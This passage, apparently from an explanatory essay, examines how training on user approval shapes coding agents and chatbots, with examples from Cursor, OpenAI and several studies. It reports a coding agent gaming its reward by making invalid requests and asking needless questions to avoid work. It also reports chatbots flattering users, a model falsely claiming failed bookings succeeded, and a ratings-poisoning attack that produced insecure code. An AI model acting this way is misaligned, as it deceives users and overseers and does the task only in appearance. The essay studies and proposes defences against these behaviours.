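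The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and users would accept about 303 and reject about 487, down from 700 rejections. On these assumptions, the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described similar training for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which edits files and runs commands. Cursor could test and release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the improvement, since delays alone affected how long people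 talked in the Chai app. Cursor did not report sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer's training also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. An invalid request could therefore spare the agent the penalty for failing a task, so training made these requests more common on tasks that the agent was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

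A later version put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In both loopholes, the model scored zero for not doing the work. The same zero is useful in Tab, where the programmer can keep typing. But an agent's user has asked it to do a job, and a zero for avoiding the job can be better than the likely penalty for a poor attempt.

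Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than simulated tests, so each attempt to game the reward "essentially becomes a bug report". This is true of faults that users or staff notice, but if a programmer accepts code with a security flaw that nobody notices, the code may stay in place for years and the reward will count it as a success. Hillel's laboratory attack, in which a few hundred hostile ratings made a model write insecure code, exploited the same kind of weakness.

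Rewarding acceptance can also favour easy suggestions. A model that suggests only closing brackets could have an excellent acceptance rate but save almost no time. Cursor's actual reward for Tab takes the size of a suggestion into account, which reduces this incentive.

The advantage of code may shrink as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often but more clearly, because they will be judging a finished result. That seems right when the result either works or fails visibly. But someone who receives thousands of lines at once may check them less carefully than a single suggested line, in which case acceptance would be weaker evidence of the code's quality.

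### Limits on the weight of approval

A low weight on approval is the simplest safeguard. Han and colleagues tried different weights and found that the moderate one avoided the repeated goodbyes, but they could choose it only after seeing the results. A weight that is safe for casual chat may still be too high for marriage advice.

A minimum quality standard deals with this better. In the business-plan example, if the developer rejects any answer with a quality score below 0.7, the flattering answer loses no matter how much weight approval has. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would reward hearts only when the reply also scores highly for helpfulness, but they left it for future work. The rule depends on an accurate quality score. Sharma's results show that a reward model can prefer a persuasive falsehood, and a flattering answer that mistakenly scored 0.75 would meet the standard.

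Developers can also limit the pressure by changing the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference datasets for the kinds of claims where people reward undeserved agreement, and rebalancing those parts before training.

Tests for sycophancy can catch some of what remains if they distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. A test that counts all agreement as a fault would favour a chatbot that contradicts people who are right. Tests also need to include what the chatbot knows about its users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional person. Putting a profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The same test without profiles would have missed this increase, and Williams's targeted model passed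 ordinary tests for a similar reason.

Measuring outcomes later gives the user time to discover a mistake. Cursor, for example, measures whether edits stay in the code, and an operator could also ask people a week later whether they were glad they had sent a message. These signals arrive less often, and Han and colleagues warn that very long-term outcomes such as continued use are harder to predict from a single reply. Rewarding continued use can also encourage the wrong behaviour, since Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them.

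Operators can also filter the training data. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove conversations that it classified as harmful, which often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it more often steered people away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to flag. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

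Human experts can define good behaviour in areas where users' approval is a poor guide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update that drew on more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Experts can't read every conversation, but they can write the standards, check samples and advise against a release.

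An expert veto works only if the company is willing to release a version that people like less. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* says that OpenAI received many complaints after it reduced sycophancy with GPT-5, and that users wanted the old model back. Newgas also blamed a botched launch, which left many people with lower usage limits and weaker models, so the complaints do not show how many users missed the flattery.
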